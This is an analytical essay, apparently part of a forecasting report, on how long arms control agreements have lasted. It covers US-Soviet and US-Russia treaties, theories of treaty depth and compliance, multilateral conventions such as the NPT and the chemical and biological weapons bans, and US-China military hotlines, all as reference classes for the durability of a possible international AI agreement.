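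The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty when its relations with Russia were unusually good. Bush and Putin had signed SORT less than three weeks before the withdrawal took effect, and Putin called the American decision a mistake but no threat to Russia's security. The Incidents at Sea agreement, by contrast, had survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the shooting down of KAL 007. The incentive to leave explains this difference better than the state of relations does.

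The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned a whole class of ground-launched missiles, both nuclear and conventional. By June 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 of them. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia replied that the missile's range was below the limit and made accusations of its own, chiefly that American launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles as well as defensive interceptors. The treaty's commission for such disputes met in 2016 and 2017 but settled nothing. The United States gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, both sides suspended their obligations, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

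If the American accusation was right, Russia had already made much of its gain by fielding a missile the United States could not match. After the treaty ended, Russia could develop others openly, including the Oreshnik, whose launch it announced through the risk reduction centres in 2024. The two governments had agreed to set up those centres in September 1987, three months before they signed the treaty, which would have banned the Oreshnik.

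Once the INF Treaty ended, the United States could match Russia's ground-launched intermediate-range missiles and respond to China, which had never joined the treaty and had built many of them. The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile sixteen days later, and in April 2024 it sent a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines.

### New START and the months since it expired

New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and it let each side inspect the other. Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* recounts that Biden and Putin extended the treaty for five years on 3 February 2021, shortly before it was due to expire, using the only extension it allowed. In February 2023 Russia announced that it was suspending key provisions, including the exchange of data. The treaty formally remained in force for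 three more years, though many of its procedures had stopped.

By September 2022, New START's cap on missiles and bombers required no cuts from either side. The United States had 659 and Russia had 540, according to the last figures they exchanged, which Lewis (2026) reports in *The 700 Club*. The treaty's end is therefore evidence against the view that only burdensome treaties end.

American officials objected mainly to what the treaty left out. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, complained that it ignored Russia's larger stock of tactical, or battlefield, nuclear weapons, Liang reported. RFE/RL also quotes him calling a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026". Kroenig and Marine (2026), in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, similarly argue that two-party frameworks no longer suffice, because China is projected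 to have 1,500 warheads by 2035. Trump instead called the treaty "badly negotiated" and said it "is being grossly violated", according to DW.

DiNanno also pointed out that the United States had weapons in reserve that it could deploy if the president ordered it. A cap that requires no cuts today can still block an expansion a government is considering, so New START was probably a greater burden than the 2022 figures suggest.

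Putin had proposed in September 2025 that both sides keep to the limits informally for another year. Washington never formally answered, which Lewis thinks offended the Russians more than a flat refusal would have. Six days after the expiry, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia would respect the limits only as long as the United States did. Negotiators in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed a six-month informal understanding. The Kremlin confirmed this, but American officials did not. Neither side appears to have announced exceeding the old limits, though outsiders have a harder time checking without data exchanges or inspections.

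Formal talks on a successor have not begun. The Kremlin said on 28 September 2026 that they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). In October, Sergey Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said that Russia and the United States had no arms control dialogue beyond occasional meetings on the sidelines of other events (RIA Novosti, 2026, *У России и США нет диалога по контролю над вооружениями*, "Russia and the US have no arms control dialogue").

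On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Putin said it would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

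The risk-reduction measures have outlasted the last of the limits. Ryabkov said in June 2026 that the hotlines still worked, that the agreements on missile launches and large strategic exercises remained in force, and that Russia did not intend to dismantle them (Vesti, *Рябков заявил о сохранении элементов стратегической стабильности с США* ["Ryabkov says elements of strategic stability with the US remain"], 2026).

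### Depth and the temptation to leave

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom offered a general explanation for this pattern in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), before most of the agreements ended. Other scholars had found that states usually comply with treaties even when nobody punishes violations. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that most treaties require little. Their measure is depth, meaning how far an agreement makes a state act differently than it would have without it. If governments mostly sign shallow agreements, a high rate of compliance is poor evidence of how they would treat a deep one.

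They illustrate the mistake with school orchestras. A school board member attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where budget cuts have reduced rehearsals by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that has made no cuts. The orchestras in both districts make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music. Governments also choose what to attempt, and they seldom spend years negotiating an agreement they expect to break.

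Downs and colleagues add a model of two states that each charge a 100 percent tariff and agree to lower it. A state that cheats gains for one period, and then the other side punishes it by raising its own tariff again for some number of periods. The condition for the agreement to hold can be written as:

G ≤ L × (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ)

Here G is the one-time gain from cheating, L is the loss in each period of punishment, and T is the number of periods punishment lasts. The discount factor δ is how much a state values the next period compared with the present. With their value of 0.95, two periods of punishment count for about 1.85 times L, and permanent punishment counts for 19 times L. As the promised tariff cut grows, G rises faster than L. In their example, two periods of punishment can sustain a cut of 5 percent, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain one above 37.19 percent.

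Those figures come from an invented trade example, but the reasoning also applies to leaving a treaty lawfully. A government gains almost nothing by quitting the hotline, so it needs no threat of punishment to stay. In 2001 the United States expected to gain a missile defence by quitting the ABM Treaty, and it was willing to lose START II as a result.

Downs and colleagues judged both SALT agreements shallow. SALT I froze land-based launchers when the United States had none under construction, let the Soviet Union finish those it was building, and allowed both sides more submarine-launched missiles. SALT II required real cuts in launchers or bombers, but it would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent. They considered the INF Treaty and START I deeper, since START I cut missiles and bombers by about 30 percent and warheads by 40 percent. But they were unsure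 how deep these treaties were, because the Soviet Union had collapsed and nobody could say how many weapons Moscow would have kept without them.

The later record supports part of their argument. The INF Treaty was deep and had weak enforcement, and it ended after an alleged deliberate violation. But START I was also deep and ran its full fifteen years, while the shallow SALT I agreement lasted only five because that was its term. Depth is a poor guide to how many years a treaty will last, though a better one to whether a government will want to leave early.

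### Do states mean to comply?

Chayes and Chayes (1993), who were among the scholars under attack, presume in *On compliance* that states generally intend to keep their agreements. This is a working assumption, since they concede that no data could establish how well states comply overall. In their view, breaches usually come from vague wording, a lack of money or administrative capacity, or social and economic changes that a government cannot control. They therefore favor discussion, assistance and greater transparency over punishment, which is costly and may set off a long series of retaliations.

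This approach also offers an answer to the orchestra story. States negotiate treaties to serve their interests, so they naturally sign ones they are willing to keep, and the resulting cooperation is still worth having. This is a fair defence of shallow agreements, but it gives a forecaster little reason to expect states to comply as well with deeper ones.

Both schools can cite the treaties on oil pollution from ships. Between 1954 and 1978, governments limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge, but tankers kept discharging three to thirty times the legal amount. Governments then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance became almost perfect. The new equipment was easy to inspect, which fits the argument for openness. But ports could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, costing its operator about $20,000 a day. Downs and colleagues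 attribute much of the change to that threat.

The ABM Treaty had a similar episode. In 1983 the Americans discovered that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, although the treaty allowed radars of that type only on a country's borders, facing outwards. After years of complaints, Moscow admitted the breach in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The treaty survived because the two sides treated the violation as a problem to solve, much as Chayes and Chayes would advise. However, Washington had also imposed a penalty by refusing to conclude a new treaty on long-range weapons while the radar stood.

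The INF dispute is harder to explain as a misunderstanding, because the range limit was clear, Russia was able to obey it, and the two sides had a commission in which to talk. The American exit from the ABM Treaty falls outside the debate, since the United States used the withdrawal clause and violated nothing by leaving. A treaty can therefore have a high rate of compliance and still not last long, so a forecaster needs a separate estimate of the chance that a government will leave.

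### How far the comparison goes

Having only two parties did not make the limitation treaties last, but these treaties differ from the risk-reduction measures in more than how much they required. Four of the eight limitation treaties that took effect had fixed terms, and none of the risk-reduction measures did, so a fairer comparison leaves those four out. Of the twelve open-ended agreements that remain, eight are risk-reduction measures and four are limitation treaties (ABM, INF and the two on testing). Two of the twelve have ended, both of them limitation treaties. If the two endings had fallen among the twelve at random, the chance that both would be limitation treaties would have been 4/12 × 3/11, or about 9 percent.

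This evidence is suggestive, but the sample is very small and the two endings weren't independent, since the United States withdrew both times. Leaving out the fixed-term treaties may also hide some of the effect of depth, because governments have more reason to put an end date on a limit they may come to regret than on a telephone line.

In each of the pairs from 1972 and 1987, the same governments signed both agreements within days or months of each other, yet the limits ended and the channel or rules of conduct survived. The signing dates therefore explain little of the difference. When the limits ended matters more for a forecast about AI. The United States left the ABM Treaty after almost thirty years and the INF Treaty after thirty-one, well past the five- and ten-year dates for judging an AI arrangement. A forecaster can accept that depth makes withdrawal more likely and still expect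 a deep agreement to reach its tenth year, provided its term is long enough.

Technology can also change the depth of an agreement after governments have signed it. The main restrictions of the ABM Treaty stayed the same from 1974 to 2002, but the United States gave up more by following them as interceptors improved and North Korea developed missiles. AI has been advancing much faster than missile defence did, so a government that gives up little by accepting a limit on AI could be giving up a lot within a few years.

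The number of parties to an agreement may be connected to its depth. Downs and colleagues observe that many deep agreements have few members, and that agreements with many members tend to be shallow. They suggest that selection may explain this, because members can set and enforce a stricter standard if governments admit only states that will seldom need to break the rules. They say they do not know whether states have to choose between depth and wide membership. If states must choose, a broad convention may have kept the great powers in because it required little of them.

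## How well have broad multilateral conventions held the great powers?

The Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere in 1963. China refused to join, exploded its first nuclear bomb in October 1964, and went on testing above ground until 1980. The treaty is still in force and would appear on any list of conventions that have survived, but it has never bound China, one of the three largest nuclear powers.

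A bilateral treaty ends when either side leaves, as Helfer explains in *Terminating Treaties* (2012), while a treaty with many members normally continues for the rest. Comparing treaties by whether they formally remain in force therefore favors conventions. A fairer comparison uses joint membership, or whether both great powers are still parties.

The table shows where the United States, Russia and China stand on eight arms control conventions. Russia's dates before 1991 are those of the Soviet Union.

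| Convention and year it opened | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Joined 1963 | Joined 1963 | Never joined |
| Outer Space, 1967 | Joined 1967 | Joined 1967 | Joined 1983 |
| Non-Proliferation, 1968 | Joined 1970 | Joined 1970 | Joined 1992 |
| Biological Weapons, 1972 | Joined 1975 | Joined 1975 | Joined 1984 |
| Chemical Weapons, 1993 | Joined 1997 | Joined 1997 | Joined 1997 |
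| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1996 (not in force) | Signed, never ratified | Ratified 2000, revoked ratification 2023 | Signed, never ratified |
| Ottawa (anti-personnel mines), 1997 | Never joined | Never joined | Never joined |
| Cluster Munitions, 2008 | Never joined | Never joined | Never joined |

Between them, the United States, Russia and China have become full members of conventions in force fourteen times, and none has ever left one. The United States and Russia are both in five of the eight conventions, and the United States and China are both in four. Russia came closest to leaving in 2023, when it revoked its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but it remains a signatory, and the treaty had never taken effect.

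That treaty is also an exception to the rule that conventions can operate without a great power. It cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of all three states in the table. Helfer notes that lawyers assume the treaty, once in force, would end if one of the 44 withdrew.

The perfect record covers only the treaties these governments chose to join. All three stayed out of the two conventions that would have required them to give up mines and cluster munitions they wanted to keep. In 2023 the United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine, lawfully, because it had never joined the convention banning them. Counting every pairing of state and treaty in the table gives fourteen memberships out of twenty-four, or 58 percent, but that figure combines the chance of joining with the chance of staying.

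### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has different rules for two groups of states. The five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, may keep their weapons and promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members promise never to acquire any, and they accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 the members extended it indefinitely.

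The great powers would gain very little by leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which does not cap their arsenals and discourages almost every other country from building nuclear weapons. Their long membership is therefore weak evidence of how they would treat a convention that limited their own forces.

North Korea, which joined the NPT in 1985, is the only state to have announced that it had left. Inspectors who arrived in 1992 found signs that it had produced more plutonium, which can be used in bombs, than it had declared. In March 1993, North Korea gave notice of withdrawal. The NPT allows withdrawal on three months' notice, under much the same supreme-interests condition as the ABM Treaty. The United States opened talks, and North Korea suspended its notice one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

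In October 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused it of running a secret uranium enrichment programme. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the required notice in 1993. It tested a bomb in 2006 and five more by 2017. The other members have never settled whether the withdrawal was legally valid. South Korea and Japan, which had the most to fear, stayed in the treaty.

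About every five years, NPT members hold a review conference, which they try to end with a document that everyone accepts. The latest ran for four weeks in New York and ended on 22 May 2026 without such a document. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), an important obstacle was a paragraph declaring that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told the association that the American delegation insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected that language and objected that the drafters had dropped an earlier passage condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites.

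The 2026 NPT review conference was the third in a row to fail. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East, and Russia objected in 2022 to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. The 2026 conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". RIA Novosti reported that Russia's foreign ministry saw no tragedy in it. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) concludes that these conferences should not focus on regional disputes, even if they cannot ignore them.

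Viet may be right about the treaty's credibility, but the failure to agree on a final document does not change any member's obligations. A great power was central to the dispute in all three years, and none withdrew from the treaty over it. Members still hold the conferences, so the treaty is not dormant, but they have not agreed on a joint assessment since 2010.

Iran is the NPT member most likely to leave. It joined in 1970, and in 2025 the IAEA's board found that it had broken its inspection agreement. The United States and Israel bombed its nuclear sites that June and began a wider war in February 2026. In September, Iranian lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill to parliament's leadership, according to PressTV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*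 (2026) described an intense debate in mid-November.

Iran's government had not decided by 23 November whether to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Its foreign ministry spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, confirmed that day that Iran was still a party, according to Sputnik's *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国，尚未决定退出* (2026) ("Iran's foreign ministry: Iran is still a party to the NPT and has not decided to leave"). The secretary of Iran's security council, Mohsen Rezaei, had earlier warned that Iran might leave if military action against it resumed. The head of a parliamentary committee told RIA Novosti that several exit bills were ready and awaited a decision from the authorities.

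Iran's cooperation with inspectors is less secure than its membership. Earlier in November, Baghaei said the attacks, not an Iranian suspension, had disrupted normal inspections, Sputnik's Persian service reported. On 19 November Iran refused unlimited inspections, according to PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Its ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, argued that blaming Iran for the disruption confused the victim with the aggressor. These accounts come from Iranian and Russian state media, but they agree on the legal position.

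By some calculations, states do not carry out about 90 percent of their threats to leave international bodies (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2026, *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*). That figure is of limited help with Iran, since few of the governments that made those threats had been bombed. The notice period puts a firmer limit on how soon Iran could lawfully leave. If it gave notice in December 2026, it would remain a member until March 2027.

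### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States, Russia and China each have a veto.

The United States had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, so it gave up little by joining the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union enlarged its programme between signing the convention in 1972 and ratifying it in 1975. It set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drugs enterprise but did much of its work on weapons. At its height, the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

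In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention but had no right to visit the plant. The outside world learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

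The Soviet Union had violated the convention on an enormous scale for seventeen years. The convention stayed in force throughout and both superpowers remained members, so it would count as a success if judged by either formal survival or joint membership. The Soviet Union had no reason to withdraw, because it would have lost the cover that membership gave and freed the Americans to restart their own work.

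Attempts to add inspections failed. In September 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits stopped in the mid-1990s because Russia would not open its military laboratories. Meanwhile, all members of the convention were negotiating an inspection system for it. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose American defence and commercial secrets.

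The United States still accuses Russia of keeping an offensive biological weapons programme, which Russia denies. In 2022 Russia complained to the Security Council about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation, and the proposal failed. Outsiders have as much trouble seeing what happens in an AI developer's data centre as in a laboratory, so a ban on certain kinds of AI development could fail in the same way even if no party withdrew.

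### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Diplomats separated biological from chemical weapons around 1970 to finish the easier treaty first, and the 1972 biological weapons convention committed its members to keep negotiating a ban on chemical weapons. Those negotiations took twenty more years. Armies valued chemical weapons more than biological ones, the chemical industry worried about its secrets, and the Soviet Union resisted intrusive inspections on its territory until 1987.

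The resulting convention took effect in April 1997. Members must declare and destroy their chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a permanent body in The Hague, sends inspectors to check that they do and to visit ordinary chemical plants. A member that suspects another of a violation can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere on the other's territory, but no government used that right in the convention's first 25 years.

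Eight states declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Russia had some 40,000 tonnes and finished destroying them in September 2017. The United States had almost 28,000 tonnes and finished in July 2023. Both missed the final deadline of April 2012, the Americans by eleven years, mainly because burning or neutralising old munitions safely was slow and expensive and communities near the plants objected. In December 2011 the members voted 101 to 1, with Iran opposed, to let the work continue with extra reporting. Their decision fits the view of Chayes and Chayes that many breaches come from a lack of capacity.

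The Chemical Weapons Convention looks like the best counterexample to the idea that great powers stay only in undemanding treaties, though it was less deep than the tonnage destroyed suggests. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom define a treaty's depth as how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. Nearly every state is a member of the convention, it has inspectors, and it required the United States and Russia to destroy their entire chemical arsenals. But Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, eight years before the convention opened for signature. Russia had inherited ageing weapons it could barely afford to guard, and foreign governments helped pay to destroy them.

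The Chemical Weapons Convention has been less successful at stopping members from using chemical weapons. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. Syria handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later found that the Syrian air force had carried out further attacks, including one with chlorine that killed 43 people in Douma in April 2018. In April 2021 the other members suspended Syria's voting rights.

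Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury in March 2018. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) confirmed which agent was used, but not who used it. In 2024 the United States accused Russian forces of using chloropicrin, a choking agent, against Ukrainian troops. Russia denies both charges. It lost influence in the OPCW when it failed to win re-election to the executive council in November 2023, but it remains a member and has found it more useful to dispute the evidence than to leave.

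### Recent departures

The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020. The treaty, signed in 1992, let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. It had 34 members in Europe and North America and was not open to all states on equal terms. Washington complained that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near its border with Georgia. Russia feared that the remaining members would pass their photographs to Washington, asked for guarantees that they wouldn't, and left in December 2021. The treaty remains in force among more than thirty states, but their flights no longer cover the two countries that mattered most.

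The Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, had never lost a member before 2025. That summer Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave the required six months' notice. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, and Finland's and Poland's early in 2026. Lithuania had also become the first state to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions, in March 2025. Ukraine told the United Nations that it was suspending the mine ban, although the Ottawa Convention has no provision for suspension. A member at war also cannot complete a withdrawal until the fighting ends.

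All five governments gave the threat from Russia as their reason. Russia had stayed outside the ban and laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. Its neighbours had accepted a limit that their most likely enemy had not, and this became a much greater disadvantage after 2022. The conventions remain in force for well over a hundred other members, most of them far from Russia.

The United States has left several civilian bodies and agreements since January 2025. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a review of US membership in all intergovernmental organisations, as von Borzyskowski and Vabulas recount in *Exit from International Organizations* (2025). The country left the World Health Organization (WHO) in January 2026 and is due to leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural body, on 31 December.

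On 7 January 2026 Trump announced plans to leave 66 more international bodies. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that the list is less sweeping than it looks. The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and the list includes only a handful of them. Most of the other bodies outside the UN system were forums, funds or coalitions, and a few of the UN institutions listed, such as the UN University, have no member states. Some of the exits may never happen, because many bodies require a waiting period during which a government can change its mind.

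None of the arms control conventions in the table was on the list, but the 1992 UN climate convention was. The Paris Agreement, concluded under that convention, shows that a treaty can continue after one of the two powers leaves. The United States and China formally joined it together in September 2016. The United States left in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026, while China remained a member throughout. The United States has therefore left a broad treaty to which China belongs, which a forecaster who studied only arms control would not expect.

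### How often states leave, and whether others follow

Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, made the first systematic count of withdrawals from multilateral agreements. He found 1,547 between 1945 and 2004, or about one for every 21 of the 32,021 ratifications. From 1975 on, a state left a multilateral agreement every ten days on average. But only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, or 3.5 percent, had ever lost a member through withdrawal. The share was 14 percent among treaties from the first five years after the war, perhaps because states were abandoning outdated agreements.

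Helfer built his database mainly from the treaty records of the United Nations, the International Labour Organization and the Council of Europe. He left out treaties with no exit clause and exit notices that states revoked before they took effect, such as North Korea's 1993 notice. He also left out bilateral treaties, partly because a single exit ends them and partly because the records were poorer, though he noted that the UN had recorded many more exits from them. His figures therefore can't show how much better or worse a two-party deal would do.

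Helfer's figures have other limits for a forecaster. The 1,547 exits include some from treaties dating back to 1900, while the 5,416 treaties are all from after 1945, so dividing one by the other would not give a valid exit rate. Every exit counts equally, whether a small state dropped an obsolete labour rule or a nuclear power left an arms treaty. Helfer's sources were also not precise enough to show whether some countries leave more often than others.

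A newer count, *Damaged Relations* (Schmidt 2023), found a much lower rate. It used the UN's treaty series from 1945 to 2010 and found 572 exits against 74,255 ratifications, or about one for every 130. Part of the gap comes from the definition of an exit, since Schmidt counted only cases in which one state left while others remained bound, and excluded withdrawals that states had coordinated. The two rates differ by a factor of six, so a forecaster using either needs to know what it counts.

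Schmidt also compared how often other states ratified agreements with a departing state before and after it left a treaty. Over the seven years after an exit, the treaty's other members ratified 7.9 percent fewer agreements with that state, while nonmembers showed no similar change. After exits from security and economic treaties, the decline extended to agreements on other subjects. If this holds for great powers, a convention offers some protection that a bilateral deal lacks, because a government that leaves it offends many partners at once. But an average drop of 7.9 percent is small compared with what the United States hoped to gain by leaving the ABM Treaty.

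Research is mixed on whether withdrawals from international organisations spread. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas counted 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, with no upward trend. Most involved one state with a particular complaint, and in about half the cases the state later returned. But when a powerful state leaves, it makes others more likely to leave too. Britain left the UN's industrial development agency in 2012, and eight more countries had followed by 2017. Argentina announced in February 2025 that it would follow the United States out of the WHO, but no country followed when the United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020.

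International organisations usually survive the loss of one member. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, reports that about one withdrawal in six preceded the death of the organisation, and that the risk rose when a larger share of the members left. Organisations survived the exit of a region's dominant power more often than they died, because the remaining members sometimes reformed the body to win it back. These results concern organisations with a secretariat and regular meetings, which the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention largely lack.

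Heinkelmann-Wild's *ExitUS Dataset* lists more than 160 occasions since 1945 on which the United States withdrew support from an international agreement or organisation, about two a year. They were not confined to recent years, periods of American decline or presidents who preferred to act alone. The definition of withdrawing support is broad, so the count includes more than treaty exits. Even so, the five arms control conventions the United States has never left are a small and favourable sample of its behaviour.

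## How have comparable agreements between the United States and China fared?

In December 1997 a Chinese naval officer asked Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, what he had been thinking during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (2014), Prueher answered, "I remember wishing I had your telephone number." Within five months the two governments had agreed to set up a hotline between their presidents and hold regular talks on safety at sea. Prueher was ambassador in Beijing when an American reconnaissance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001. He telephoned the foreign ministry and the military, but neither would answer or call back.

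Agreements between the United States and China are a third reference class. They involve the two governments that would make an AI deal and, like the US–Soviet risk-reduction measures, are bilateral and limit no weapons. However, there are few of them, and several overlap.

| Instrument | Form | Obligation | Interruptions | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' hotline, 1998 | Agreement | Keep a secure telephone line between the presidents | Call delayed a week in 1999 | No known withdrawal |
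| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, 1998 | Agreement | Meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air | No meetings in 2007; China cancelled talks in 2022 | Met in May and November 2026 |
| Defense Telephone Link, 2008 | Agreement | Arrange secure calls between senior defence officials | No contact in 2022; China refused a call in 2023 | No known withdrawal |
| Military notifications and rules for encounters, 2014 | Two voluntary memoranda | Announce major activities; keep ships and aircraft at a safe distance | Reviews stopped when maritime talks did | Reviewed encounter rules in November 2026 |
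| Pledge against commercial cyber theft, 2015 | Public statements | Don't steal business secrets to help companies | US called it broken by 2018 | No known withdrawal |
| Science and technology agreement, 1979 | Executive agreement | Provide a framework for joint research | Lapsed from August to December 2024 | Renewed to August 2029, with a narrower scope |

### The military channels

The United States and China announced the leaders' hotline in April 1998. After India tested nuclear weapons that May, President Bill Clinton used it to ask President Jiang Zemin for help dissuading Pakistan from doing the same, according to the International Crisis Group's *Risky Competition* (2022). The hotline let the two leaders talk during the crisis, although Pakistan tested anyway.

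The maritime agreement, signed in January 1998, requires even less than the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement. It arranges meetings but sets no rules of conduct and no procedure for a crisis. The two militaries held their first joint search and rescue exercise under it only after eight years of talks. They spent much of the talks arguing about the agenda. American officers wanted to discuss how ships and aircraft should behave when they met, while Chinese officers wanted to discuss why American forces were operating near China at all. The governments created separate policy talks in 2005 to move that argument out of the maritime meetings, but it continued. In December 2020 the two sides failed to hold a scheduled maritime meeting because of another dispute over the agenda, and each blamed the other.

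Some Americans wanted to copy the Soviet agreement outright. Admiral Timothy Keating proposed this in 2007, before he took over the Pacific command. Randy Schriver, a former Pentagon official, replied that the 1998 agreement already served the same purpose, and that Washington had avoided the name only because it sounded like the Cold War. He thought China cared more about stopping American reconnaissance than about safety. Admiral Gary Roughead, the head of the US Navy, objected in 2011 that a special deal would set China's navy apart when every navy should follow the same rules, and that it would treat the relationship as hostile.

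The United States formally proposed the Defense Telephone Link in February 2004, but the Chinese military gave no positive signal until 2007, and the two sides signed the agreement in February 2008. Although the link is often called a hotline, the side that wants to talk must ask at least 48 hours ahead, and the other must respond within 24 hours of the request. An office of the Central Military Commission, which runs China's armed forces, must also approve an American official's request before it reaches the intended counterpart.

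The two memoranda of November 2014 came from a proposal by Xi. One encourages the two militaries to tell each other about major activities and policy changes and to observe each other's exercises. The other sets rules for encounters, such as keeping a safe distance and not simulating attacks. Both are voluntary. A 2015 annex asks pilots to follow international safety procedures only "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements". Experts on both sides agree that the rules for encounters at sea don't apply within territorial waters. That leaves a large gap in the South China Sea, where China claims such waters around reefs and the United States rejects many of the claims.

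Officials in both countries have called the encounter rules effective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military-to-Military Relations* (2021). But dangerous encounters continued. The US Pacific Fleet reported 18 unsafe or unprofessional encounters between 2016 and late 2018, including one in which a Chinese warship came within 41 metres of an American destroyer. The Pentagon reported at least nine more, all involving aircraft, between March and May 2020. As with encounters involving the Soviet navy, these counts alone can't show whether the rules worked. Both American and Chinese experts told the International Crisis Group that most encounters were safe.

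### Four crises

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The US government said it was an accident. President Clinton asked to speak to President Jiang Zemin, who did not take the call for a week. China also suspended military contacts. When they spoke, Clinton apologised.

The collision of April 2001 killed the Chinese pilot and forced the American plane, with 24 people aboard, to land on the Chinese island of Hainan. Published accounts disagree about whether anyone used the hotline. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, write that calls on it went unanswered, while the International Crisis Group reports that neither side used it. Karson and Koh may be describing the US embassy's calls to Chinese officials, which went largely unanswered for about twelve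 hours. The few officials who picked up gave no information. If neither president tried the hotline, the incident is evidence that leaders didn't think it useful, but not that Beijing refused to answer it.

Diplomats settled the matter without the hotline, and neither side insisted on resolving who was to blame. The United States sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without permission, but did not apologise for the collision. China released the crew after eleven days and returned the aircraft three months later.

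In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. The US defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, and top general, Mark Milley, could not reach their Chinese counterparts. China then cancelled several military dialogues, including the maritime talks, and suspended others on law enforcement and climate change. Karson and Koh note that China never formally suspended the telephone link, although it was effectively unusable.

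Six months later, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Austin asked for a call through the link, but China refused, saying Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere". According to *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026), the Americans had understood that the link was meant for this kind of event.

Two other incidents tested the link less directly. In March 2009, Chinese ships harassed an American surveillance vessel, and the US defense secretary, Robert Gates, said he had not used the link. In December 2016, a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone. Its crew acknowledged radio requests to return the drone but then ignored them. Neither side seems to have used the link then either, and China returned the drone five days later.

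### Suspending talks as a signal

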